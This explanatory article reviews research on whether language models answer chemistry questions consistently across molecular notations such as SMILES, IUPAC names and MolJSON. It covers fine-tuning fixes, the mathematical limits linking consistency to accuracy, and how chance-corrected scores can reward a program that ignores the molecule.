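With this training, the smallest GPT-2 reached 14.7% consistency on forward reactions. That is still low, but GPT-4 and the other general-purpose models reached only 1%. The small GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its fine-tuning took a little over two hours on one graphics processor. Much of the general-purpose models' failure therefore probably came from a lack of practice in answering such questions in either notation.

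The researchers varied three other things:

- **Amount of data.** They trained GPT-2 on the full set of nearly a million examples. Accuracy and overall consistency both rose substantially on the two reaction tasks, but false consistency improved little. Most of the new agreement therefore came from correct answers.
- **Size of the model.** They compared four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger versions were not significantly more accurate or more consistent.
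- **Earlier training.** They also started one GPT-2 from random numbers, so that it had seen no text at all before the paired examples. It was slightly less accurate and slightly less consistent than the ordinary GPT-2.

The GPT-2 trained from random weights is the best test of whether unequal familiarity with the notations causes the disagreement. It was trained on SMILES and names equally often and still gave inconsistent answers, so an imbalance in earlier training cannot be the whole explanation. One notation may be harder to learn from than the other.

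### Penalising disagreement

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct answers but doesn't directly reward giving the same answer in both notations, so Yan and colleagues added a penalty for answers that differ between the two.

A language model assigns a probability to every output it might write. Let P(y) be the probability of output y when the model reads the reaction in SMILES, and Q(y) the probability of the same output when it reads the IUPAC names. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence depends on which set comes first, so the researchers use both directions, which makes the penalty symmetric:

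D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

Each sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose there are only two candidate products, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% when it reads SMILES but 50% each when it reads names. With natural logarithms, the first divergence is about 0.37 and the second about 0.51. Both are zero if the probabilities are the same in both notations. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the penalty is also zero when the model gives 90% to the same wrong product in both.

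The exact sums are impossible to compute, because the number of possible outputs is astronomical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. The researchers estimate the divergence by sampling instead:

1. The model reads the reaction in SMILES and generates M outputs, y₁ to y_M, at random according to P.
2. For each output, the software computes its probability under P and under Q, and takes r = log [P(y) / Q(y)].
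3. The average of r over the M outputs estimates D(P‖Q).
4. The same procedure, with outputs generated from the IUPAC names, estimates D(Q‖P).

Training adds a complication. Adjusting the model changes P, and so also changes which outputs it will generate. To allow for this, the quantity that training reduces is not the average of r alone but the average of

log P(y) × r + r

where the software treats the first r as a fixed number. If an output is much more likely from SMILES than from the names, the first term makes it less likely from SMILES, and the second makes it more likely from the names. The researchers tried weights between 0.001 and 10 for the penalty and used 1.0, which gave the best consistency. They did not choose the weight for its effect on accuracy.

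The penalty made GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5 more consistent on both reaction tasks, but it also increased false consistency, meaning agreement on wrong answers. The gap between overall and false consistency narrowed, whereas it had widened when GPT-2 was given more data, which mainly increased agreement on right answers. Accuracy changed little. Yan and colleagues call the gains in consistency "mild" in their introduction and "notable" in their results, and the models still often gave different answers.

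### Learning to translate first

The remaining fix was to teach the model to translate between the notations. Before fine-tuning GPT-2 on reactions, Yan and colleagues trained it on about 274,000 examples to convert IUPAC names to SMILES strings and vice versa. It wrote the correct SMILES string for 45.3% of names, but the correct name for only 12.7% of SMILES strings.

After the translation training, consistency on forward reactions rose from 14.7% to 23.0%, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers conclude that translation training improves surface-level consistency but not the model's chemical reasoning. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the accuracy score uses only answers in the notation the model has just read. Translation training helps a model switch notation, which affects consistency but not that score.

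The effects of translation training and the KL penalty also overlap. GPT-2 models trained only on reactions translated 2–8% of molecules correctly without the penalty and 4–15% with it. Translation training also added less when combined with the penalty. Both methods seem to work partly by linking the two notations, which is a gain even if it does not help the model predict reactions.

### The reactions that changed

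Yan and colleagues looked at individual reactions to see what the penalty had changed. Of the 300 in the test set, 46 went from inconsistent to consistent, and the team sorted these into five groups.

The largest group, with 24 reactions, contains what they call complicated reactions, which need a good understanding of chemistry and many changes to the text. Their example is the oxidation of a hydroquinone, a benzene ring with OH groups on opposite sides, by cerium(IV) ammonium nitrate, which removes electrons from it. Both OH groups lose their hydrogen and become double-bonded oxygens, and the ring is no longer aromatic. In the simplest such molecule, the SMILES string changes from `Oc1ccc(O)cc1` to `O=C1C=CC(=O)C=C1`, and the name from "benzene-1,4-diol" to "cyclohexa-2,5-diene-1,4-dione". Almost every part of the string changes, and so does most of the name, whereas the ketone needed only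 one character deleted.

On complicated reactions, the models often gave two different wrong products before the penalty and the same wrong product after it. A tester who looked only at consistency would count each of these cases as an improvement.

In the second-largest category of reactions, the two predicted products differed in where a change took place or where a chemical group was attached. In the other categories, the two answers involved different types of reaction, different numbers of steps, or a small slip in one notation, such as writing a carbon atom instead of a nitrogen.

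Training for consistency worked better on small mistakes. When the model already had the right product in one notation and a minor mistake in the other, the consistency penalty could bring both answers to the right product. Overall accuracy still hardly changed.

Six reactions went the other way, from consistent to inconsistent. Three were complicated, and the other three involved the position of a change or group. The net gain was therefore 40 reactions out of 300.

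### "Orthogonal" properties

Yan and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not inherently improve the other. Besides the repairs, their evidence comes from comparing GPT-2 small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They plotted each model's false consistency against its accuracy and fitted a straight line. They used false consistency because matching correct answers would raise both overall consistency and accuracy.

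One extra percentage point of accuracy went with 0.08 points more false consistency without the KL penalty and 0.29 points less with it. The researchers describe the correlation as minimal in both cases. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this evidence, since it leaves out the correct answers, which link accuracy and consistency, and all the data points come from one small model.

The preprint's abstract drew a broader conclusion, that the apparent orthogonality suggests the models "do not understand chemistry, as we expect them to". The abstract in *Digital Discovery* omits this and concludes that a proper assessment of scientific reasoning has to consider both consistency and accuracy. It also adds the condition that the notations be familiar. The article itself still says that the penalty did not enable the models to capture deeper chemical properties, and it calls for models that can incorporate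 prior knowledge of chemistry.

The experiments support the journal's narrower conclusion better. The results on complicated reactions show that a model can learn to give consistent answers in both notations and still be wrong, so consistency cannot substitute for accuracy. To show that the models do not understand chemistry, the researchers would also have had to distinguish failures to predict the reaction from failures to write its product in the other notation.

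## How are consistency and accuracy connected?

When a question has a single correct answer, any two correct answers to it must match, so a model that is accurate enough in both notations must also be consistent. Yan and colleagues call consistency and accuracy orthogonal, which suggests that one reveals nothing about the other, but that can't be true in general for such questions.

### The limits that accuracy sets

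Suppose a model answers 100 questions in SMILES and again in IUPAC names, and gets 90 right each time. Even if its 10 mistakes in each notation fall on different questions, it gets 80 questions right both times. Its answers match on those 80, so its consistency is at least 80%.

If a model's accuracy is a in one notation and b in the other, both as fractions, then the share of questions with at least one mistake is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). The model answers the rest, at least a + b − 1, correctly in both notations. Consistency is therefore at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative.

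The upper limit comes from questions that the model gets right in one notation and wrong in the other, because those answers cannot match. Their share is smallest when the model also gets right, in its better notation, everything it gets right in its worse one. Even then, a share equal to the difference between a and b is left over. So:

a + b − 1 ≤ consistency ≤ 1 − |a − b|

| Accuracy in one notation | Accuracy in the other | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
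|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 5% | 0% | 45% |

A model that answers 30% of questions correctly in each notation could have any consistency from 0% to 100%. It could be right about different questions in each notation and never repeat a wrong answer, or it could be right about the same 30 of 100 questions and make identical mistakes on the other 70. If its accuracy is 60% in one notation and 5% in the other, at least 55 of 100 questions have one right answer and one wrong one, so its consistency can't exceed 45%. Such a model might have trained mostly on one notation, and the limit applies however much chemistry it has learned in that notation.

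The limits apply only if the model answers in the same output format both times. They don't apply to the accuracies that Yan and colleagues report for reactions, because one is for products written in SMILES and the other for products written as names. Their yes-or-no questions have the same output format both times. For example, their fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain with 83.6% accuracy from SMILES and 81.0% from names. Its consistency was 83.6%, within the limits of 64.6% and 97.4% that follow from those accuracies.

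On yes-or-no questions, the lower limit on consistency can be higher because each question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match. A model that scores 30% in both notations is wrong both times on at least 40 of 100 questions, so its consistency is at least 40%.

### When the two can vary independently

If accuracy is the same in both notations and no higher than 50%, consistency can be anything from 0% to 100%. Above 50% accuracy, the minimum consistency rises by two points for every point of accuracy, reaching 50% at 75% accuracy and 98% at 99% accuracy. Consistency and accuracy can therefore be "orthogonal" only in weak models.

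The general-purpose models in the study were weak at this task. In *LlaSMol* (2024), which introduced the SMolInstruct data, GPT-4 predicted the right product from SMILES for 1.6% of reactions and Claude 3 Opus for 3.7%. For GPT-4, matching correct answers can therefore add at most 1.6 percentage points to consistency when the products are in SMILES. Any further agreement has to come from identical mistakes, which are unlikely because so many wrong products are possible. We would therefore expect a consistency of roughly zero from a model that is almost always wrong and whose mistakes are scattered.

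Yan and colleagues based their claim of orthogonality mainly on false consistency. With answers in a single output format, overall and false consistency are related like this:

consistency = share right both times + (share wrong both times × false consistency)

If a model is wrong both times on some questions, its false consistency can take any value, whatever its accuracy. Overall consistency can therefore be closely linked to accuracy even when false consistency is only weakly correlated with it. At 90% accuracy in both notations, the model is wrong both times on at most 10% of questions, so false consistency can add at most 10 percentage points to overall consistency.

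This measure is informative for reactions, where two identical wrong products are unlikely to be a coincidence, but useless for yes-or-no questions, where it is always 100% because there is only one possible wrong answer.

### Allowing for chance

A model's answers can agree across notations by chance. Suppose a model reads each molecule in two notations and answers at random both times, saying "not toxic" 90% of the time and "toxic" 10% of the time. Both answers will be "not toxic" in 81% of cases and "toxic" in 1%, so they will match 82% of the time even though neither depends on the molecule.

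Yan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the consistency expected by chance from the observed consistency. If the observed consistency is 91% and chance would give 82%, the corrected score is 9 points out of a possible 18, because consistency cannot exceed 100%. On questions where chance gives 50%, the highest possible score is 50. Corrected scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

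Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, also divides by the room left above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ is 9/18, or 0.5. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Cohen calculated chance agreement from how often each rater gave each answer. Two raters who both say "not toxic" to everything get no credit for agreeing, because chance agreement is then 100% and κ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

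Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use kappa for a different comparison, which they call error consistency. They ask whether two decision makers tend to be wrong about the same items. If their accuracies are a and b and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in a share of cases equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The agreement expected from accuracy alone replaces chance agreement in the formula for kappa. Two decision makers with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of two-choice questions by chance, so a high raw agreement rate shows little beyond their accuracy.

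Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to neural networks that classify images. In one experiment, each of 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. But the two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other. Their accuracy alone would not have shown that they got so many of the same images wrong.

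Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for using the same strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same sorted list.

Error consistency can also compare one model's answers in two notations. With the accuracies given above, GPT-2's two answers about the blood–brain barrier would be both right or both wrong 70.8% of the time by chance. The observed figure was 83.6%, which gives an error consistency of 0.44. The model's mistakes in SMILES and in names therefore fell on the same molecules more often than they would by chance. For reactions, the measure has the drawback that it counts two different wrong products as agreement.

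### Always giving the commoner answer

The drug-toxicity test set ClinTox compares drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved with drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, according to *MoleculeNet* (2017). The approved drugs outnumber the failed ones by 11.5 to 1 according to *SMILESGNN* (2026), and by 13.4 to 1 according to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

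On the 131 ClinTox molecules that Yan and colleagues used for testing, their fine-tuned Mistral 7B was 100% consistent. It was 92.4% accurate in both notations, and its chance-corrected consistency was 14.1. A program that ignored the molecule and always answered "not toxic" would get the same scores. Yan and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their published figures:

1. The corrected score is 14.1 and the raw score is 100, so the subtracted baseline is 85.9.
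2. The baseline is the sum of the squared shares of the two labels. The only way to divide 131 molecules that gives 85.9% is 121 with one label and 10 with the other: (121/131)² + (10/131)² = 0.859.
3. A program that always gives the commoner label is right 121 times out of 131, or 92.4%.
4. Its answer never changes, so it is 100% consistent, and its corrected score is 100 − 85.9 = 14.1.

This assumes that the baseline comes from the correct labels and not from the model's own answers. The paper is ambiguous about this, since its general formula uses the "empirical label distribution", but for yes-or-no questions it refers to the probabilities "of predicting 0 or 1". The scores suggest that the baseline comes from the labels. On ClinTox, the raw and corrected scores differ by 85.9 for each of GPT-2, Mistral and CodeT5, with and without the penalty for disagreement. These models differed in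 accuracy and consistency, so they are unlikely to have all answered "toxic" equally often. If the baseline had come from each model's own answers, the program that always says "not toxic" would have had a baseline of 100 and a corrected score of zero.

The same calculation works for the other yes-or-no test sets. HIV covers activity against the virus, SIDER covers side effects, and BBBP covers the blood–brain barrier.

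| Test set | Commoner and rarer label | Subtracted baseline | Always the commoner answer: accuracy | Always the commoner answer: corrected consistency | Mistral: accuracy (SMILES, names) | Mistral: corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox | 121, 10 | 85.9 | 92.4 | 14.1 | 92.4, 92.4 | 14.1 |
| HIV | 286, 14 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 8.9 | 95.7, 95.3 | 8.6 |
| SIDER | 198, 102 | 55.1 | 66.0 | 44.9 | 65.0, 66.0 | 43.2 |
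| BBBP | 129, 60 | 56.7 | 68.3 | 43.3 | 68.3, 76.7 | 28.5 |

Mistral's HIV scores are exactly what the program would get if it made one correct exception when reading SMILES. Its SIDER scores fit a program that made five exceptions when reading SMILES, four of them wrong. If Mistral answered this way, Cohen's kappa would be zero on both sets, because its answers from names would never have varied. Yet the subtraction method gives Mistral almost the highest possible score on both.

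The figures don't prove that Mistral always gave the more common answer. On ClinTox, its accuracy would have been the same if it had recognised three toxic drugs and wrongly called three harmless ones toxic. Its published consistency is "100 ± 4.8", where 4.8 is the spread across training runs. An average of 100% would require every run to be perfectly consistent, which would leave no spread, so the 100% must describe a single run, and others must have scored lower.

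Even so, the scores don't distinguish a model that has learned about toxicity from a program that has learned nothing. On SIDER, the corrected score is misleading. No fine-tuned model exceeded the program's accuracy of 66.0% in either notation, and the model whose scores were most like the program's had the highest corrected consistency.

BBBP is the exception. GPT-2 and CodeT5 were between 81% and 86% accurate, above the program's 68.3%, so they had learned something about which molecules reach the brain. But their corrected consistency was only 26.9 and 29.0, below the program's 43.3.

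Other models may also have always given the more common answer, which would earn them identical scores on the same test set. On the larger test sets in *LlaSMol*, all four models fine-tuned on SMolInstruct scored 96.7% on HIV, and three of them scored 69.0% on BBBP. Galactica, a science model without that fine-tuning, got the same two scores.

Error consistency doesn't expose the habit either. A program that always says "not toxic" is wrong about the same ten drugs in both notations, so its error consistency is a perfect 1. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on toxic molecules and on non-toxic ones, is only 50%. *Accurate Clinical Toxicity Prediction using Multi-task Deep Neural Nets* (2022) reports a balanced accuracy of about 96% on ClinTox for its best model, which shows that the data contains something to learn. Another safeguard is to publish the program's score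 next to the model's, as *ProtModernBERT* (2026) does in its tests of a protein model.

### The same problem with numbers

For numerical answers, Yan and colleagues start with a baseline, the average squared difference expected between two unrelated predictions, and subtract the average squared difference between the model's two predictions. A higher corrected score is better. Their formula calculates the baseline from the variance of each model's predictions, but the published results again imply the same baseline for every model, 9.4 for solubility and 2.6 for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water).

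A program that always gave the average solubility would have no disagreement and would get the highest possible corrected score, 9.4. The best fine-tuned model got 7.3. If the baseline is twice the variance of the correct values, the program's average squared error would be about 4.7. CodeT5's error was far lower than that when it read SMILES (0.9), but higher when it read names (5.4).

Accuracy limits how inconsistent a model's predictions can be. If its predictions from two representations of the same subject are both close to the correct value, they are also close to each other. The root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions can't exceed the sum of their root-mean-square errors.

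### A program with perfect consistency and no chemistry

Anyone who looks at the answers of a program that always says "not toxic" will notice that they never change. A slightly longer program avoids this:

1. Convert the notation into a canonical SMILES string.
2. Count the characters in the string. Answer yes if the number is odd and no if it is even.

The first step is to put strings in canonical form, as *LlaSMol* recommends for training and using chemistry models. Its best model's accuracy at predicting reaction products was 9.6 percentage points higher with canonical strings than without them.

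The second step has nothing to do with chemistry. If the software's canonical string for aspirin is the one in ChEBI, it has 21 characters. The program will then answer yes whether it is given "aspirin", the IUPAC name or any valid SMILES string, and whether the question is about solubility, toxicity or anything else. A hash function, which always turns the same text into the same scrambled number, would work as well as the character count.

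The program is 100% consistent. Suppose that half the molecules in a test have the property and that half have strings of odd length. Chance agreement is then 50%, whether calculated from the correct labels or the program's answers. The program still gets the highest possible score after chance agreement is subtracted, and its kappa is 1. Its error consistency is also 1, because it is wrong about the same molecules in every notation. But its accuracy will be about 50% unless string length is related to the property.

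## Do newer models, and other subjects, show the same dependence on notation?

Since Yan and colleagues' study, researchers have compared newer models on as many as nine notations, and accuracy still depends on the notation. Most of this later work reports a model's average score in each notation but doesn't measure consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer about the same molecule in different notations.

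When the answers are in the same format, the gap between two average accuracies is the minimum share of answers that differed. Equal averages don't prove consistency unless they are high.

### Nine notations and sixteen models

*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* tested 16 models on eight tasks, such as counting atoms, matching a molecule to a written description and telling similar molecules apart. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three specialised in chemistry. The researchers asked about properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure, partly because models may have seen the answers to older test sets in training.

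One of the tasks covers four separate properties, so there were 11 measures for each model. For each measure, the researchers found the notation with the highest score and counted another notation as tied if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. The table shows how often each notation was best or tied for best.

| Notation | How it writes a molecule | Best or tied, out of 176 |
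|---|---|---|
| CML | Lists of atoms and bonds in a markup language | 81 |
| MolJSON | Lists of atoms and bonds in JSON, a common data format | 75 |
| InChI | A layered code that begins with the chemical formula | 72 |
| Canonical SMILES | One standard string, without marks for handedness | 66 |
| IUPAC name | A systematic name | 64 |
| Isomeric SMILES | SMILES with marks for handedness | 63 |
| Randomised SMILES | SMILES with the atoms in a random order | 38 |
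| DeepSMILES | SMILES without paired parentheses or paired ring digits | 30 |
| SELFIES | Bracketed symbols that always decode to a valid molecule | 13 |

The total of 176 is 16 models times 11 measures. The paper gives 128, which counts the four properties as one.

No notation was best on every task. IUPAC names were best or tied for all 16 models at matching molecules to descriptions, but for none at counting atoms. InChI was best or tied for 12 models at counting atoms, which the researchers suggest is because it includes the molecular formula. The InChI for aspirin starts with C9H8O4, so a model can copy the number of carbons instead of working it out. IUPAC names have a similar advantage in the matching task because descriptions often contain pieces of systematic names. A chemist would also count atoms more easily from a formula than from a SMILES string, so this kind of difference is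 compatible with understanding the molecule.

The notations were not always equivalent. The paper's canonical string for the amino acid alanine leaves out the handedness that its name specifies. The models did badly on questions about electric charge when given names or SELFIES, and the researchers explain that neither notation includes the charge. If so, the models lacked the information they needed, and their wrong answers don't count against them.

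Some of the gaps were large even when the notations contained the same information. When counting sites that can form hydrogen bonds, Qwen3-4B was right 30% of the time from SMILES and 79% from CML. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 81% and 98%. A right count and a wrong count can't match, so Qwen3-4B's consistency was at most 51% and GPT-5.4 Mini's was at most 83%.

Yan and colleagues attributed their models' better results with names to familiarity. MolJSON's second place is harder to explain that way, because the format appeared in April 2026, after the release of all 16 models. However, the models had seen plenty of JSON, and MolJSON states every bond explicitly, which leaves them less to work out.

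Training on chemistry made some models more dependent on notation. ChemDFM-R, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained further on chemistry, wrote valid molecules for 97.6% of descriptions when asked for canonical SMILES, but for none when asked for CML, MolJSON or InChI. The training had raised its accuracy with SMILES, from 26% to 92% on one yes-or-no task. But guessing would normally score well above 26% on such a task, which suggests that the original model often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to respond.

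Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, had earlier tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open models predict measured properties, such as solubility and toxicity, from five notations. Across all tasks and models, the models did significantly better with InChI and IUPAC names than with SMILES. On the blood–brain barrier task, GPT-4o scored 63.8 with SMILES and 71.1 with InChI, on a scale where guessing earns 50. On ClinTox, however, its scores ranged only from 43.8 to 54.2, so it showed little ability with any of the five notations.

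The ranking of notations also changed when Baker and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt. With SELFIES, Llama 3.1's score on the blood–brain barrier task rose from 52.0, the lowest of its five notations, to 87.4, the highest. The examples were molecules similar to the one in the question, with their correct answers, so the model may have copied those answers without reading SELFIES any better.

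### Reading a molecule and writing one

*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, which introduced MolJSON, separates two abilities that Yan and colleagues measured together. The researchers put 78,045 questions to GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, and some of the same questions to Claude Haiku 4.5. They used molecules added to PubChem after GPT-5's release, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. None of the questions required knowledge of reactions or toxicity.

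To test reading, they asked for the smallest number of bonds between two halogen atoms in a molecule. To test writing, they asked for any molecule that met a list of conditions, such as a certain number of rings. GPT-5's accuracy was as follows:

| Task | SMILES | IUPAC names | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bonds between two atoms | 92.2% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Write a molecule that meets the conditions | 64.0% | 76.3% | 95.3% |

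The paper gives only these averages, but they are high enough to put limits on the consistency. On the counting task, GPT-5 must have given the same answer from SMILES and from the name for between 74.9% and 90.5% of molecules. It cannot have done this by repeating one answer, since the most common distance was correct for only about 7% of the molecules. Yan and colleagues found a consistency of 0% to 1% for the general-purpose models they tested. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but the task is also different, because a number is written the same way whichever notation the question uses.

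GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly for 92.3% of molecules, so it could usually recover the atoms and bonds from the string. It converted SMILES to IUPAC names correctly for only 43.5%. It converted names to MolJSON correctly for 71.0% and names to SMILES for 43.7%. Yan and colleagues' scoring required a model to write every product as both a SMILES string and an IUPAC name, so a model with these abilities would often lose points for a product it had worked out correctly.

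MolJSON had an advantage in the test because the prompts included a full specification of the format whenever the model had to write it, and because the researchers who ran the test had designed the notation. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* reports a smaller lead for MolJSON over SMILES.

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between knowing about a molecule and writing its structure. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 50 simple questions that each tested one skill. Reasoning models answered about 90% of the property questions correctly. The ten models scored between 44.5% and 78.8% when converting common names such as "quinine" into IUPAC names, and between 29.4% and 56.6% when converting common names into SMILES.

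Hu and colleagues conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck for language models in chemistry. On a harder set of 203 questions, they attribute about 82% of the variation in overall scores to the answers in SMILES, but some of that relationship exists only because the overall score includes those answers. The simple questions show that a model can know what quinine does and fail to write its structure. They don't measure consistency, because they don't test whether the model would describe quinine the same way if given the structure.

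### Why o3-mini scored 0.3% in one study and 80% in another

Yan and colleagues' study and *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* report different translation scores for o3-mini because they used different molecules, scoring and prompting.

The 80% comes from unusually easy molecules. The researchers built each one by attaching six common chemical groups to a benzene ring, so the model only had to recognise the groups and number their positions. On more typical drug-like molecules from the ZINC database, o3-mini named 10% correctly at its low setting, 18% at medium and 29% at high. The model numbered the positions correctly at least 80% of the time on single rings, but only about 20% of the time on pairs of rings that share a side.

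The researchers also scored more generously, accepting any name that the program OPSIN could convert back to the right structure, whereas Yan and colleagues count only identical output as a match. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the difference, because it scored the same names both ways. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, named 9.0% of molecules correctly by structure, but only 2.5% of its names matched the reference text. For ChemDFM-R, the figures were 72.2% and 51.8%.

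If exact matching cut o3-mini's 10% on ZINC molecules by as much as it cut GPT-5.6 Luna's score, o3-mini would still score about 3%, ten times the score in Yan and colleagues' test. Scoring therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The rest presumably comes from the molecules and the prompts, including how much reasoning each prompt allowed, since o3-mini's score on the ZINC molecules almost tripled between its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

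The same study shows how a change of notation can expose a shortcut. The researchers marked two atoms in a SMILES string and asked how many bonds separated them. With canonical strings, o3-mini at its high setting was right 89% of the time. Those strings always began at one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other often revealed the distance. When the researchers reordered the atoms at random, scores at all three settings fell by about 40%. They conclude that the models may use rules of thumb to read SMILES instead of reconstructing the whole molecule. Here the drop is evidence that the models relied on a surface feature, because the researchers can identify the feature.

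### Changing the wording and keeping the molecule

Inae and colleagues varied both the notation and the wording of the questions. They tested 23 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 4,484 questions. For most tasks, they had another model write ten versions of the instructions, checked by hand that all ten asked for the same thing, and used four.

Accuracy on ClinTox depended heavily on the wording. Across the four versions, Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 90.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 23.6% to 89.9%.

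Llama 3's lowest and highest scores add up to 100%, and they are what a program would score on these 148 drugs by calling all of them toxic or none of them. The 81-point swing is therefore probably because Llama 3 gave the same answer for nearly every drug, with the wording determining which answer, rather than because it judged the drugs well under one wording and badly under another. Some wordings may have encouraged this. For example, "Classify the molecule with respect to clinical trial toxicity" doesn't indicate which outcome counts as a yes.

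Other models' scores did not vary at all across the four wordings. Gemma 2 scored 90.5% on ClinTox, 23.0% on the blood–brain barrier and 54.6% on BACE, a test of whether molecules block a particular enzyme. Galactica scored 9.5%, 77.0% and 45.4% on the same tests. The two models' scores on each test add up to 100%, as they would if Gemma 2 always answered no and Galactica always answered yes. Galactica also scored exactly 50% on whether a molecule contains a given chemical group, under all four wordings and from both SMILES and IUPAC names. These two models had the steadiest scores in this comparison, but apparently they ignored the molecule.

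The effects of notation that Inae and colleagues highlight are smaller. In the largest, a chemistry model deciding whether two notations stand for the same molecule did 27.3 percentage points better with names. On another task, Llama 2 did 13.3 points better with SMILES. These figures are averages over four wordings. A researcher who used only one wording could easily mistake its effect for an effect of the notation.

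The absolute scores probably understate what the newest models can do, because Inae and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. In the bond-counting test described above, GPT-5 used an average of 1,021 tokens with MolJSON, its easiest notation, and 1,854 with SMILES.

### Pictures of molecules

Some models accept images as well as text, so they can also be given a molecule as a drawing of its structure. Inae and colleagues asked models for the product of a reaction, giving the starting materials either in SMILES or as drawings. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right product.

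| Model | From SMILES | From drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 0.5% |

Chemists usually prefer the drawing, so what people find familiar doesn't predict what a model reads well. If the two versions used the same reactions, Claude Sonnet 5 can have given matching answers on at most 61.5% of them.

Misreading the drawings could account for most of Claude Sonnet 5's loss. In a separate task, the model converted single drawings into the correct SMILES string 63.3% of the time. A reaction often has several ingredients, and at that rate the model would read all of three drawings correctly only about a quarter of the time. A quarter of 49.7% is about 12%, close to its actual score. The estimate is rough because the two tasks used different molecules, but it shows that the gap could exist without any difference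 in how well the model predicts reactions.

The researchers also tried giving only the chemical formula of each ingredient. Because a formula leaves out how the atoms are joined, many molecules can share one, so it is not an equivalent notation.

### The same question, answer by answer

Baker and colleagues, Inae and colleagues, and the two studies that tested MolJSON all report average scores when comparing notations. Each tested a model on the same molecules in several notations, so the researchers could calculate consistency from the answers they already have.

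*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* includes one figure for individual molecules. Of 100 molecules from ZINC, o3-mini named 16 from both canonical and randomly ordered SMILES. It named 29 from the canonical strings and about as many from the randomly ordered ones, but these nearly equal averages don't show that it failed on 13 of the 29 when the order of the atoms changed. If its successes in the two notations had been unrelated, it would have named about 8 from both, so they were partly but far from fully shared.

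*Same Question, Different Answers* examined this kind of hidden disagreement outside chemistry. The researchers reworded questions from two factual datasets (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500), and put them to 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. They switched off the random choice of tokens so that only the wording could change the answer. A model wrote the new versions, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases.

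For each question, the researchers compared the original answer's grade with the most common grade across all the wordings. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, commonest grade | Questions whose grade differed | Questions with conflicting grades among the wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
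| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Accuracy hardly moved because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong.

These percentages only approximate inconsistency as defined here. Answers to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement, which hides some inconsistency. A switch from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a change. A few rewordings also altered the meaning, which may partly explain the smallest differences.

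Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more stable, but none was fully stable. When models failed a question in its original wording, they often answered it correctly in at least one other wording. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had knowledge they couldn't reliably retrieve, but trying several wordings also gives a model more chances to guess right.

As a remedy, they had models reword each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so rewording mainly made it more willing to answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

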